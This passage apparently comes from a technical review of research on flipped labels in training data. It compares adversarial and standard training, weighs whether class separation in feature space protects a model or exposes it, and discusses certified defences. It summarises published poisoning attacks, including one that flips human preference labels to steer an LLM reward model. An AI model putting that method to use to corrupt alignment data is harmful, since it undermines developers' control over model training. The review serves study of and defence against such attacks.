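of those labels. The right-hand term counts mistakes that happen to match a flipped label. With ten classes and 10% flips, the expression is about 0.011 + 0.889A, which rises whenever A does. Apart from sampling error, the noisy labels therefore pick the same epoch as clean ones would. This holds only if the network hasn't trained on those pictures and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips, and an attacker who chooses the flips can break the second condition.

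### Different losses and different kinds of flip

Changing the loss function can matter more than switching from PGD training to TRADES. A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the network predicts. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With a symmetric loss, random flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best weights stay the same until the flip rate is high enough to bring the scaling factor down to zero.

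Chen and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy in TRADES with a combination of two symmetric losses. At a 40% flip rate, this raised last-epoch clean accuracy from 60.2% to 77.9% and robust accuracy from 26.1% to 45.9%. When the labels were correct, it lowered final robust accuracy from 55.6% to 49.8%. Their full method, NRAT, also makes the consistency term symmetric between the original and perturbed predictions. At a 40% flip rate, it reached 75.9% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy at the last epoch.

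The same replacement failed in PGD training. Clean accuracy was below 30%, but measured robust accuracy was above 60%. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the attack must have been moving many images towards their correct classes.

With a nominal 40% of pair flips, PGD training finished with 73.7% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy, and TRADES with 70.9% and 40.6%, all higher than with random flips. Chen and colleagues point out that standard training usually has more trouble with pair flips than with random ones, so a ranking of standard and adversarial training under one kind of flip may not hold under the other. Part of the improvement could come from having fewer flipped labels. The researchers swapped labels within four pairs of classes and left frogs and ships unchanged, so if the 40% applies only to the eight affected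 classes, the overall flip rate is 32%.

Regularisation also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues combined NRAT with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as to its inputs. Robust accuracy then fell by less than 5 points between the best and last epochs at every flip rate. A network trained this way might look insensitive to flips at the last epoch, while one trained with the same objective but without the perturbation would not.

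Discarding suspect examples has limited benefit. Hu and colleagues leave the m examples with the highest adversarial loss out of each update, and choose m by trying several values. With 10% flips on CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels were wrong, but they chose an m of 300 at a radius of 2 and 500 at a radius of 8. High loss apparently doesn't identify wrong labels reliably enough to justify discarding 5,000 examples. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 29.8% when they removed suspect examples before adversarial training and 31.0% when they kept every example.

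### The few paired results at 10% flips or below

Hardly any studies compare standard and adversarial training at low flip rates, and there seem to be no paired results for permanent random flips at 1%, 2% or 5%. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) calls adversarial training against label poisoning "underexplored", but its method addresses a different question because its adversary changes labels instead of images. *NoiLIn* starts at a 5% flip rate but keeps redrawing the flips.

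Hu and colleagues report results for both standard and adversarially trained networks at a 10% flip rate. They used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST, another small network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. Each cell below lists the standard network's figure first, then the adversarially trained network's. The MNIST radii are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy without flips | Drop at 10% flips, in points | Loss relative to starting accuracy | Growth in error |
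|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% / 99.5% | 0.19 / 0.39 | 0.2% / 0.4% | 39% / 80% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.4% / 99.2% | 0.09 / 0.77 | 0.1% / 0.8% | 15% / 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 92.5% / 89.8% | 30.3 / 26.8 | 33% / 30% | 402% / 262% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 92.6% / 85.5% | 30.8 / 26.0 | 33% / 30% | 418% / 179% |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 73.7% / 67.1% | 44.1 / 36.0 | 60% / 54% | 167% / 109% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 73.9% / 55.1% | 44.5 / 26.2 | 60% / 47% | 170% / 58% |

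The slope is a tenth of the drop. By every measure in the table, the adversarially trained network is more sensitive than the standard one on MNIST and less sensitive on both CIFAR datasets.

Something besides the flips probably changed between the CIFAR runs with and without random flips. The standard network lost 30 points at a flip rate of 10% and should have lost far more at 40%, but it lost only another 4.6 at a radius of 2. Lemire Paquin and colleagues' standard network lost 24 points in total at 40%.

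Leaving out the runs without flips avoids that problem, but which network loses more then depends on the flip rate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2, the standard network lost 3.3 points and the adversarially trained one lost 1.9 when the flip rate rose from 10% to 20%. When it rose from 10% to 40%, they lost 4.6 and 15.9 points, respectively. Results at 20% or 40% therefore can't be reliably extrapolated to 1%.

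Run-to-run variation is also a problem. Standard training doesn't use the attack radius, so the standard networks listed under two radii are in effect repeats of the same experiment. At 20% flips on CIFAR-10, they scored 58.9% and 57.3%. That 1.6-point gap is larger than the 1.4-point difference in how much accuracy the two networks lost when flips rose from 10% to 20%.

The MNIST result is more plausible, but it may not carry over to larger networks or longer training. The standard LeNet lost only 0.6 points at a flip rate of 40%, so it had probably memorised few of the flipped labels. Adversarial training therefore had little memorisation to prevent, but it could still make the task harder. In Zhu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the standard network did memorise the flipped labels, and adversarial training helped.

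Hu and colleagues also trained with ten random seeds on MNIST with 40% of labels flipped. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points for the standard network and 0.87 for the adversarially trained one. Variation at 10% flips may well be smaller, but the 0.2-point difference at a radius of 0.1 amounts to only about 20 test images. The difference of nearly 0.7 points at a radius of 0.2 is better evidence.

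Robust accuracy varied far more. The standard network's robust accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.1% when 10% of the labels were flipped, which seems to contradict Sanyal and colleagues. With 40% flipped, one run reached 88.4%, but ten runs averaged 59.3% with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, so the apparent benefit from flipping labels could easily be chance.

Hu and colleagues' class-pair flips allow another comparison at a low rate. They changed labels in five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so their nominal 10% is about 5% overall if it applies within those classes. At that rate and an attack radius of 2, the standard network lost 2.2 points and the adversarially trained one lost 1.3. At a radius of 8, the standard network lost 2.8 points and the adversarially trained one lost 10.1, which at face value reverses the ranking. The reversal depends entirely on the step from no flips to 10%, as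 do the implausible drops under random flips. From a nominal 10% to 20% at the larger radius, the standard network lost 2.7 points and the adversarially trained one lost only 2.0.

*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) is a less direct comparison because its method is related to adversarial training but different from it. The method adds a term to the training loss that pushes class boundaries away from the training pictures. With random labels on 55,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training pictures, a flip rate of about 82.5%, its average test error was below 10%, against more than 40% for an ordinary network. This large benefit under extreme noise doesn't show how large the effect is at the lightest noise tested, which was 5,000 random labels, or a 7.5% flip rate.

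### How many training runs would settle it

A direct test needs four groups of networks: standard and adversarially trained, each with and without flips. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two drops in clean accuracy. If each network's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each group has n independent runs, the standard error of that difference is 2σ/√n. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, one needs

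n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ².

With σ = 0.2 points and δ = 0.3 points, n is 13.9, which rounds up to 14 runs per group, or 56 in all. The number of runs grows with the square of σ. If σ is 0.3 points, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues found for their standard network without flips, the test needs 32 runs per group.

A difference of 0.3 points is roughly what one might look for at a flip rate of 1%, if the standard network loses 0.6 points of accuracy there and adversarial training halves that drop. At 5%, the same assumptions give a difference of 1.5 points, and the formula gives less than one run per group, though three or four would still be sensible to check the standard deviation. An experiment at 5% or 10% therefore needs few runs, so the number of runs required does not explain the shortage of paired results at those rates.

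Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about eight forward and backward passes per update instead of one, so the 28 adversarially trained networks in the 56-run design take about as much compute as 224 standard ones.

Each run should draw its own flips, since otherwise the result applies only to one set of wrong labels. Saving the clean and robust accuracy at every epoch gives both the best-epoch and last-epoch comparisons without further training. Testing standard training, PGD training and TRADES at flip rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, with 14 runs per combination, requires training 210 networks at one attack radius. A second radius for the two adversarial methods raises the total to 350.

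## The case that distance in feature space protects against flipped labels

The argument is that a model is safer from flipped labels when its features separate the classes widely. Flipped labels can move the boundaries between classes in feature space, but this changes the predictions only for points that a boundary moves across. If the distance between classes is large compared with the spread within each class, few points lie near a boundary, so a small shift should do little harm.

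### A shifted boundary between two classes

The effect is easy to calculate for a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each point to the class whose average is closer. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with centres at +μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. The boundary is at 0, and the error rate is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

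Now relabel a random 10% of the positive class as negative, which is 5% of all the labels. The points still labelled positive have the same average as before, μ. The points labelled negative now include one true positive for every ten true negatives, so their average is (−10μ + μ)/11, or about −0.818μ. The boundary moves to the midpoint of the two averages, 0.091μ, and the error becomes

½Φ(−0.909μ/σ) + ½Φ(−1.091μ/σ).

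| μ/σ | Error before | Error after | Increase in points | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.87% | 15.97% | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.45% | 0.18 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.186% | 0.05 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0072% | 0.004 | 128% |

The absolute harm is smaller at a ratio of 3 than at 1, but it rises to a peak at about 1.7 before it falls. The boundary always shifts by 9.1% of μ, so it moves further when the classes are further apart. Past the peak, the points near the boundary thin out fast enough to outweigh the larger shift. The relative growth in error keeps rising with the ratio, so someone who measures sensitivity that way would conclude that separation makes flips worse.

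Overall error also hides most of the damage to the relabelled class. At a ratio of 1, the relabelled class's error rises by 2.3 points while the other class's error falls by 2.1. At a ratio of 3, the relabelled class's error rises by only 0.18 points.

Relabelling a random 10% of each class moves the class averages to +0.8μ and −0.8μ and leaves the boundary at 0. With enough data, evenly spread random flips don't harm this classifier, however far apart the classes are. An attacker gains little by choosing which positives to relabel. Relabelling the 10% of positives closest to the boundary moves the boundary only 0.018σ further than relabelling a random 10%.

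### Attackers who insert points

The most detailed study of separation and poisoning is *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It considers an attacker who inserts new points and chooses both their positions and their labels. A label-flipping attacker, by contrast, can only change the labels of existing points.

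An attacker who can insert points anywhere can do much more damage than one who can only flip labels. In the centroid example, suppose the attacker leaves the existing labels unchanged and inserts one point labelled negative for every ten true negatives, all at position u. The boundary then moves by (μ + u)/22. With u = μ, this is the same shift as label flipping produced. With u = 10μ, the shift is μ/2, and at μ/σ = 3 the error is 3.3% instead of 0.19%.

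Suya and colleagues derive the optimal attack on two equally common classes, which are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and centres γ₁ < γ₂. The classifier minimises hinge loss, which is zero for points at least one unit inside the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly as points move from there towards the wrong side. Its weight is fixed at +1 or −1, so training determines only where the boundary lies and which side is positive. The attacker may insert points anywhere between −u and u, up to a fraction ε of the number of original points.

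They prove that the attacker can do no better than to place every inserted point at one of the two ends, with the wrong label. There are then two possible outcomes. If the range is wide enough, the classifier swaps its two sides, and its error becomes 100% minus what it was. Otherwise the boundary moves by some distance s, and the error is

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ).

This is the centroid formula with a different shift. Suya and colleagues conclude that a larger ratio of separation to spread and a smaller range for the inserted points usually make a classifier more robust.

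Greater separation between the classes lowers the error after poisoning, but it does not always reduce the harm, measured as the increase over the clean error. The synthetic tests use centres 10 apart, 3% inserted points and a range from −20 to 20, which is too narrow to make the classifier swap sides. When half the distance between the centres is 1, 2, 3 and 5 times σ, the theorem gives poisoned errors of about 16.0%, 2.7%, 0.8% and 0.3%. The increases over the clean error are 0.13, 0.38, 0.66 and 0.27 percentage points, so the harm rises before it falls, as in the centroid example.

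### MNIST 1–7 and Enron

For real data, Suya and colleagues projected every point onto the direction that a clean linear classifier uses. Sep is the distance between the two class averages in that direction, SD is the within-class standard deviation, and Size is the width of the range in which the attacker may place points. They then ran the best known attacks on linear support vector machines with 3% inserted points.

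| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

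The ranking broadly fits the argument, but Adult fits only because the ratios exclude test points that the clean classifier already got wrong. Including them lowers Adult's Sep/SD to 1.45, close to Enron's, even though the attack did little harm on Adult.

Enron's two classes also overlap less than their Sep/SD of 1.18 suggests. If the classes were normally distributed, that value would imply a clean error of about 28%, but the actual error is 2.9%. Much of the spread must come from emails so far on the correct side of the boundary that a small shift in it wouldn't misclassify them. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails nearest the boundary, the clean error dropped to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33.1 percentage points to the error.

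The attacker's freedom to place points far apart probably explains part of the gap. On Enron, the inserted points could lie about 100 times as far apart as the class averages, compared with about four times for the digits 1 and 7. An attacker who can only flip labels doesn't have that freedom. It isn't the whole explanation, though, because the attack still added 25.6 points on Enron after an outlier filter raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11.

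Two experiments on the digits 1 and 7 help separate the factors. In one, the researchers let inserted pixel values go up to 10, although the maximum in real pictures is 1. Sep/SD stayed at 6.25, but the harm rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In the other, they repeatedly replaced the points farthest from the boundary with copies of those closest to it. Sep/SD fell to 4.55 and the harm rose to 8.1 points, while the clean error changed little.

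The second change also lowered Sep/Size, from 0.23 to 0.12. In the first experiment, lowering Sep/Size to 0.12 by itself raised the harm to only 3.6 points. Crowding near the boundary therefore probably accounts for most of the remaining 4.5 points, which is the best evidence in the study that separation protects against flipped labels.

### Do better features help?

Suya and colleagues also tested whether a better network makes a linear classifier trained on its features harder to poison. They took features for CIFAR-10 trucks and ships from a LeNet and from a ResNet-18 at several points in its training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attack did less harm, and each ratio's correlation with that harm was −0.98. When they trained the network without trucks and ships, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Because the two ratios mostly rose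 together, we can't tell from this test which one protected the classifier.

The pattern also did not hold across different kinds of network. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a higher Sep/SD than a simple network on MNIST (6.36 against 4.58) and a higher Sep/Size, yet poisoning added 13.7 points of error to the ResNet-18 and 9.6 to the simple network.

Evidence is mixed on whether better features protect against actual label flips. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear classifiers on fixed features of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Features from an EfficientNet-B0 gave a more accurate classifier than features from a ResNet-18 when the labels were clean, but a less accurate one when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.3% with the EfficientNet-B0 features and from 82.6% to 73.6% with the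 ResNet-18 features.

The number of features probably matters. EfficientNet-B0 produces 1,280 per picture and the ResNet-18 produces 512, so a ten-class linear classifier on EfficientNet-B0's features has 12,800 weights to fit 5,000 labels. Nearly 99% of the between-class signal that Wang and Zhang measured lay in the 40 directions along which the features varied most. The other directions did little to separate the class averages, but the classifier could still use them to fit individual flipped labels. Keeping only about 60 directions brought the EfficientNet-B0 classifier back to 86.1% accuracy.

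Penalising large weights worked even better. With a penalty tuned on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, the classifiers reached 87.4% on EfficientNet-B0 features and 80.6% on ResNet-18 features, despite the flips. When classes are well separated, a classifier can therefore stay accurate despite many random flips, but only if something stops it from fitting the flips in the directions that don't separate the classes.

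### Attacks on part of a class

An attacker may target only some of the points, as with the relabelled truck clips. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets with different amounts of class separation and label noise. They divided each dataset into clusters and looked for the smallest number of inserted points that would make a linear classifier misclassify half of a chosen cluster. On average, this number rose with class separation and fell as more of the original labels were random.

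In one poorly separated dataset, attacking the hardest of four example groups took inserted points equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated dataset, attacking each of four groups took between about 5% and 36%. These results show that separation increases the number of inserted points an attack needs but doesn't protect every group equally. Two groups in the well-separated dataset were similar in size and distance from the boundary, and the clean classifier got both entirely right, yet attacking one took only half as many inserted points as attacking the other.

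The best predictor was how much worse a classifier has to fit the rest of the data to get the group wrong. The boundary can move past a group at the edge of its class without crossing many other points, but this is harder when correctly labelled points surround the group. The same measure predicted how hard groups in the Adult data were to attack, while neither a group's size nor the clean accuracy on it did.

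### Margins and certified flips

A certificate against label flipping guarantees that a prediction would stay the same after any set of up to r flips. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, derive one by adding flips of their own. Imagine flipping every training label independently with probability q, training a two-class classifier, and repeating this many times. The prediction is the class that wins most often, and p is its share of the votes. No attack with r flips can change the winner if

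r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.4, a 90% majority guarantees a prediction against 6 flipped labels, a 99% majority against 19 and a 99.9% majority against 34. With q = 0.1, even a 99.9% majority guarantees it against only one. Raising q increases the number of flips a given majority protects against, but the noisier labels also make the votes less unanimous. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips.

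Distance in feature space enters through the vote. Their classifier is a least-squares fit on fixed features, so its output for a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, where each yᵢ is 0 or 1. It predicts class 1 if the sum is at least ½. Flipping label i changes the sum by the size of αᵢ. If the sum is a distance m from ½ and no weight is larger than a, an attacker needs at least m/a flips. If the weights sum to about one, the vote under random flips is nearly unanimous when (1 − 2q)m is several times larger than

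√(q(1 − q) · Σ αᵢ²).

Good features help by putting the sum far from ½, but the weights also have to be spread over many training points. If a point's prediction depends heavily on a few labels, it can have a large margin and still be easy to flip, so isolated points are a problem for this view.

The guarantees are substantial on easy data. On Dogfish, which has 1,800 training pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 23 chosen flips (1.3% of the labels) were enough to change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test pictures. Their classifier was provably right on 81.3% of the test pictures after any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, it was provably right on half the test pictures after any 175 flips (0.35% of the labels). These figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for each test picture, so a single poisoned training set would probably do less damage.

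Another kind of certificate comes from splitting the training set into separate parts, training a classifier on each and letting them vote. A flip affects only one part, so the number of flips the ensemble is guaranteed to withstand is about half the vote gap between the top two classes. This assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand. Suppose ten classifiers vote nine to one, with ties going to the original winner. An attacker has to change five votes, so the usual method guarantees 4 flips. If changing any one vote takes 30 flips, the guarantee rises to 149.

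They compute those numbers exactly by treating very wide neural networks as kernel methods. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) had already done this, but its method was practical only for a few hundred training points. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with the new method certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts with the old one. A single chosen flip is evidently far from enough to change most of these classifiers, although the result applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

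### Richer features and reward models

Attackers can also flip preference labels. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how few of these choices an attacker has to reverse to produce a particular reward model.

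Their reward model is a linear function of fixed features. Let Φ now be a matrix with one column for each comparison, containing the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let θ list the probabilities that annotators prefer the first answer. The trained model depends on the labels only through the product Φθ. An attacker with a plan θ_A can therefore switch to any cheaper set of labels θ for which

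Φθ = Φθ_A.

Suppose there is one feature, its differences in three comparisons are 1, 1 and 2, and annotators prefer the first answer each time. The differences total 4 over the comparisons where the first answer is preferred. Reversing the first two choices lowers this total to 2, and so does reversing only the third, so one flip produces the same reward model as two. If we add a second feature whose differences are 0, 0 and 1, the two plans give different totals, and the single flip no longer has the same effect as the other two.

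Every additional feature adds a condition of this kind. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one set of features can express everything another can, and both can express the attacker's target, then the attacker needs at least as many flips with the richer set. Their proof allows fractional flips, though, as if many annotators had judged each pair.

The theorem supports using richer features, but it isn't about distance. Multiplying every feature by ten would put all the points ten times as far apart without changing the minimum number of flips an attacker needs. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed. If training can change them too, the attacker may need far fewer flips.

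In experiments, Kusaka and colleagues started with an attack that reversed 5% of the choices to make a language model write longer answers. With 160,800 comparisons, their method removed 30.4% of the flips for a model with 3,072 features and 20.0% for one with 5,120. The reduced attacks still lengthened the answers, though often by less. The reduction in flips was smaller for the model with more features, as the theorem would suggest, but the models also differed in other ways.

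*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fewest labels that have to change before some linear classifier can fit all of them and also give a chosen wrong answer on one test point. For 6,920 film-review sentences, the upper bound averaged 1,758 flips with simple word-based features and 1,142 with features from BERT, a pretrained language model. The lower count for BERT seems to contradict the idea that distance in feature space protects against flipped labels. But the count includes training sentences that the classifier would get wrong without any attack, and BERT features probably leave fewer of those, so the lower count doesn't show that they are easier to poison.

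The same study shows that the effect of flipped labels can depend heavily on the training method. For handwritten 4s and 0s, flipping an average of 10.8 of the 1,404 labels was enough for *some* linear classifier to fit every label and misclassify the test digit. When Gupta and colleagues made those flips and trained a classifier in the ordinary way, it misclassified the test digit only 17% of the time.

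## The case that distance in feature space exposes a model to flipped labels

Distance can also leave a mislabelled example without correctly labelled neighbours to counteract its flipped label. If a cat picture labelled "truck" lies among many other cats in feature space, a model can fit that label only by predicting "truck" for that picture and "cat" for the ones close around it. Fitting the label barely changes the model's other predictions when the picture lies far from every other cat. Features that spread a class out should therefore make its flipped labels easier to memorise.

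In *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023) describe the training points that networks memorise as isolated points in sparse regions. However, their formal definition of such a point depends on how much the point changes the weights, so it does not prove the link with distance.

Isolation is a problem only in models where training points stop influencing one another beyond some range. The defence in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) finds the k nearest neighbours of each training point and gives the point their most common label if a large enough share of them have it. These neighbours count however far away they are, so an isolated cat with a flipped label gets its correct label back if enough of them are labelled as cats.

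### One flipped label in kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression makes that range explicit. It predicts from the similarity between a new point and each training point, often using the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Here ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which one training point noticeably affects predictions. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, give the prediction as

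f(x) = K(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where y lists the training labels, K holds the similarities between training points, and K(x, X) holds the similarities between x and each training point. The penalty λ discourages the model from fitting every label exactly. With labels of +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

Suppose n training points truly belong to class +1, and one of them has the flipped label −1. If all n points coincide, every entry of K is 1 and the labels add up to n − 2. The prediction at that location is

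(n − 2)/(n + λ).

The prediction is positive whenever n exceeds 2, so the flip does not change the predicted label. With λ = 0.1, the prediction is 0.32 for three points and 0.79 for ten.

If the points are many length-scales apart, K is nearly the identity matrix, and each point affects only its own surroundings. The prediction at the flipped point is then

−1/(1 + λ),

or −0.91 with the same penalty. A larger penalty brings this closer to zero but never makes it positive, so the model always fits the wrong label.

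Between these extremes, suppose every pair of points has the same similarity s, and let a = 1 − s + λ. The prediction at the flipped point is

−1 + (λ/a) · (1 + s(n − 2)/(a + ns)).

With ten points and λ = 0.1, this is positive only if the points are within about 0.40 length-scales of one another. That limit rises only to 0.46 with a very large number of points, so the correct neighbours have to be close, and adding more at the same distance helps very little.

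### How far the wrong answer spreads

A model can fit a flipped label and still misclassify few test points. When the training points are many length-scales apart, the nearest one dominates each prediction, so the model behaves like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. If the classes don't overlap, flipping 5% of the labels therefore causes a test error of about 5%.

Moving the points even further apart doesn't raise this error. The region around the flipped point gets larger, but it contains the same share of the test points. In this model, isolation can lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped at random.

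At intermediate distances, a flipped label can reduce accuracy much less. For example, ten training points with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 are 1.18 length-scales apart. If one label is flipped, the prediction at that point is −0.71, so the model has fitted the wrong label. But the prediction at a new point equally far from all ten is +0.71, because the nine correct labels outweigh the flipped one. The model misclassifies a test point 1.18 length-scales from the other nine only if it lies within about 0.76 length-scales of the flipped point. In a space with many dimensions, random points are rarely so much closer to one training point than to the rest, so a model can memorise a flip and lose almost no accuracy.

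Isolation is more dangerous when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If ten training points coincide, the attacker has to flip six labels to change the prediction there. If the points are far apart, flipping the label nearest a test point is enough to change its prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this kind of attack to estimate how easily their defence could be defeated on MNIST. They ranked the training labels by distance from the test image in feature space and flipped them one at a time until the prediction changed.

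### Close neighbours protect only with a penalty

With λ = 0, the model fits every label exactly unless two points coincide, and a close neighbour can then make the effect of a flip much larger. Suppose two points have a similarity of 0.99 (0.14 length-scales apart), and one is labelled +1 while the other has been flipped to −1. To fit both labels, the model gives them weights of +100 and −100. One length-scale beyond the flipped point, the prediction is −8.5, far outside the range of the labels. With λ = 0.1, the prediction there is −0.78.

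An experiment in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* shows the same danger with many points. The true function was zero everywhere, the labels were pure noise, and the inputs were spread over a sphere, so adding data brought the points closer together. With a Gaussian kernel and no penalty, the overfitting was catastrophic, meaning the error kept growing. Adding a penalty made it benign. A Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training point, gave tempered overfitting even without a penalty. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) proves that this difference depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. Exponential decay, as in the Gaussian kernel, leads to catastrophic overfitting, while slower polynomial decay leads to tempered overfitting.

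Changing the length-scale doesn't solve the problem. A narrow kernel limits the effect of each wrong label to nearby points but predicts almost zero between training points, while a wide one learns the overall pattern but spreads the noise. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of input dimensions, no choice of length-scale brings the error of an unpenalised model to zero as the data grow. Their result concerns squared error on evenly spaced points. Classification depends only on the sign of the prediction, so predictions near zero may do less harm than the theorem suggests.

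Stopping a neural network's training early can have the same effect as a penalty. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) consider two inputs a distance d apart whose labels differ by Δ. A network with one hidden layer can fit both only if its weights move at least about Δ/d from their random starting values, ignoring constants. If the flipped point is ten times closer to a correctly labelled neighbour, this minimum is ten times as large.

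They also prove that an early-stopped network can classify every point in a set of clusters correctly if the clusters are tight and their centres are distinct enough for the network to tell apart. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, this holds even if up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong. In a simulation with two clusters of 200 points and about 15% of the labels flipped, the network learned the true classes within a few iterations. Close neighbours delayed memorisation of the flipped labels but did not prevent it, and the network had overfitted them by iteration 4,500.

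### Two digits with added noise

Sanyal and colleagues directly varied the distance between training points in an experiment they call toy-MNIST. They picked one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then made 4,000 training examples, each a copy of one of the two pictures with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at a radius of 64 on the 0 to 255 scale.

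When the noise variance was low, the network could not fit the flipped labels, so its training error stayed high, but its clean and adversarial test errors were low. With more variance, the network used the noise in individual pictures to memorise their wrong labels. Training error fell to zero, clean test error rose, and adversarial error rose even more. At a variance of 1, clean error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

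The distances between pictures help explain this result. Each picture has 784 pixels, so two noisy copies of the same original are about 40σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Suppose the originals of two different digits are 10 apart. With σ = 0.01, copies of the same digit are only 0.4 apart. With σ = 1, they are about 39.6 apart and copies of different digits are about 40.8 apart, so a picture is hardly closer to its own class than to the other. The classes are still easy to separate along the line between the two originals, because each original is five standard deviations from the midpoint. A network can therefore use the many other directions to memorise flipped labels and still classify new pictures correctly.

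This is good evidence that spread within a class makes memorisation easier. We can learn little from it about the distance between classes, because the two original pictures stayed the same distance apart throughout. The researchers also varied distances between input pictures, which a network can change when it computes its features.

### Flipped labels spread out the features

The link can also run in the other direction, from memorised flips to spread-out features. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, start from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres move as far apart as possible. They measured how flipped labels disturb this pattern on *test* pictures, using

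NC₁ = (1/N) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where N is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance between class centres, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. A larger value means more spread relative to the distance between classes. Nguyen and colleagues call this dilation. They measured memorisation by adding up the distances between the features of the training pictures with corrupted labels and the test centres of their true classes.

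They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and gave random labels to between 2.5% and 40% of the training pictures. With two classes, half of those labels stay correct, so the flip rates were about 1.25% to 20%. The square root of the dilation rose roughly linearly with memorisation, except when memorisation was large. Networks trained with cross-entropy and with label smoothing followed the same line, but label smoothing led to less memorisation, less dilation and, in nearly all cases, higher test accuracy.

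Their explanation is that a network tends to give similar pictures similar features. To classify a mislabelled cat as a truck, it has to move that cat's features towards those of trucks, which pulls the features of similar test cats in the same direction. The test features spread out in a similar but less clear pattern when the researchers gave part of each class a new label of its own, so the labels needn't be wrong for this to happen.

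Label smoothing seems to have little effect on accuracy at low flip rates. In a larger test on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, giving random labels to 10% of the pictures (a flip rate of 9%) lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.6 points with cross-entropy and 7.0 with label smoothing. For a VGG-13, another image network, the drops were 4.3 and 5.2 points. Most of these accuracies had standard deviations of more than a point, so the test doesn't show that label smoothing reduced the harm.

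### Is spread a cause or an effect?

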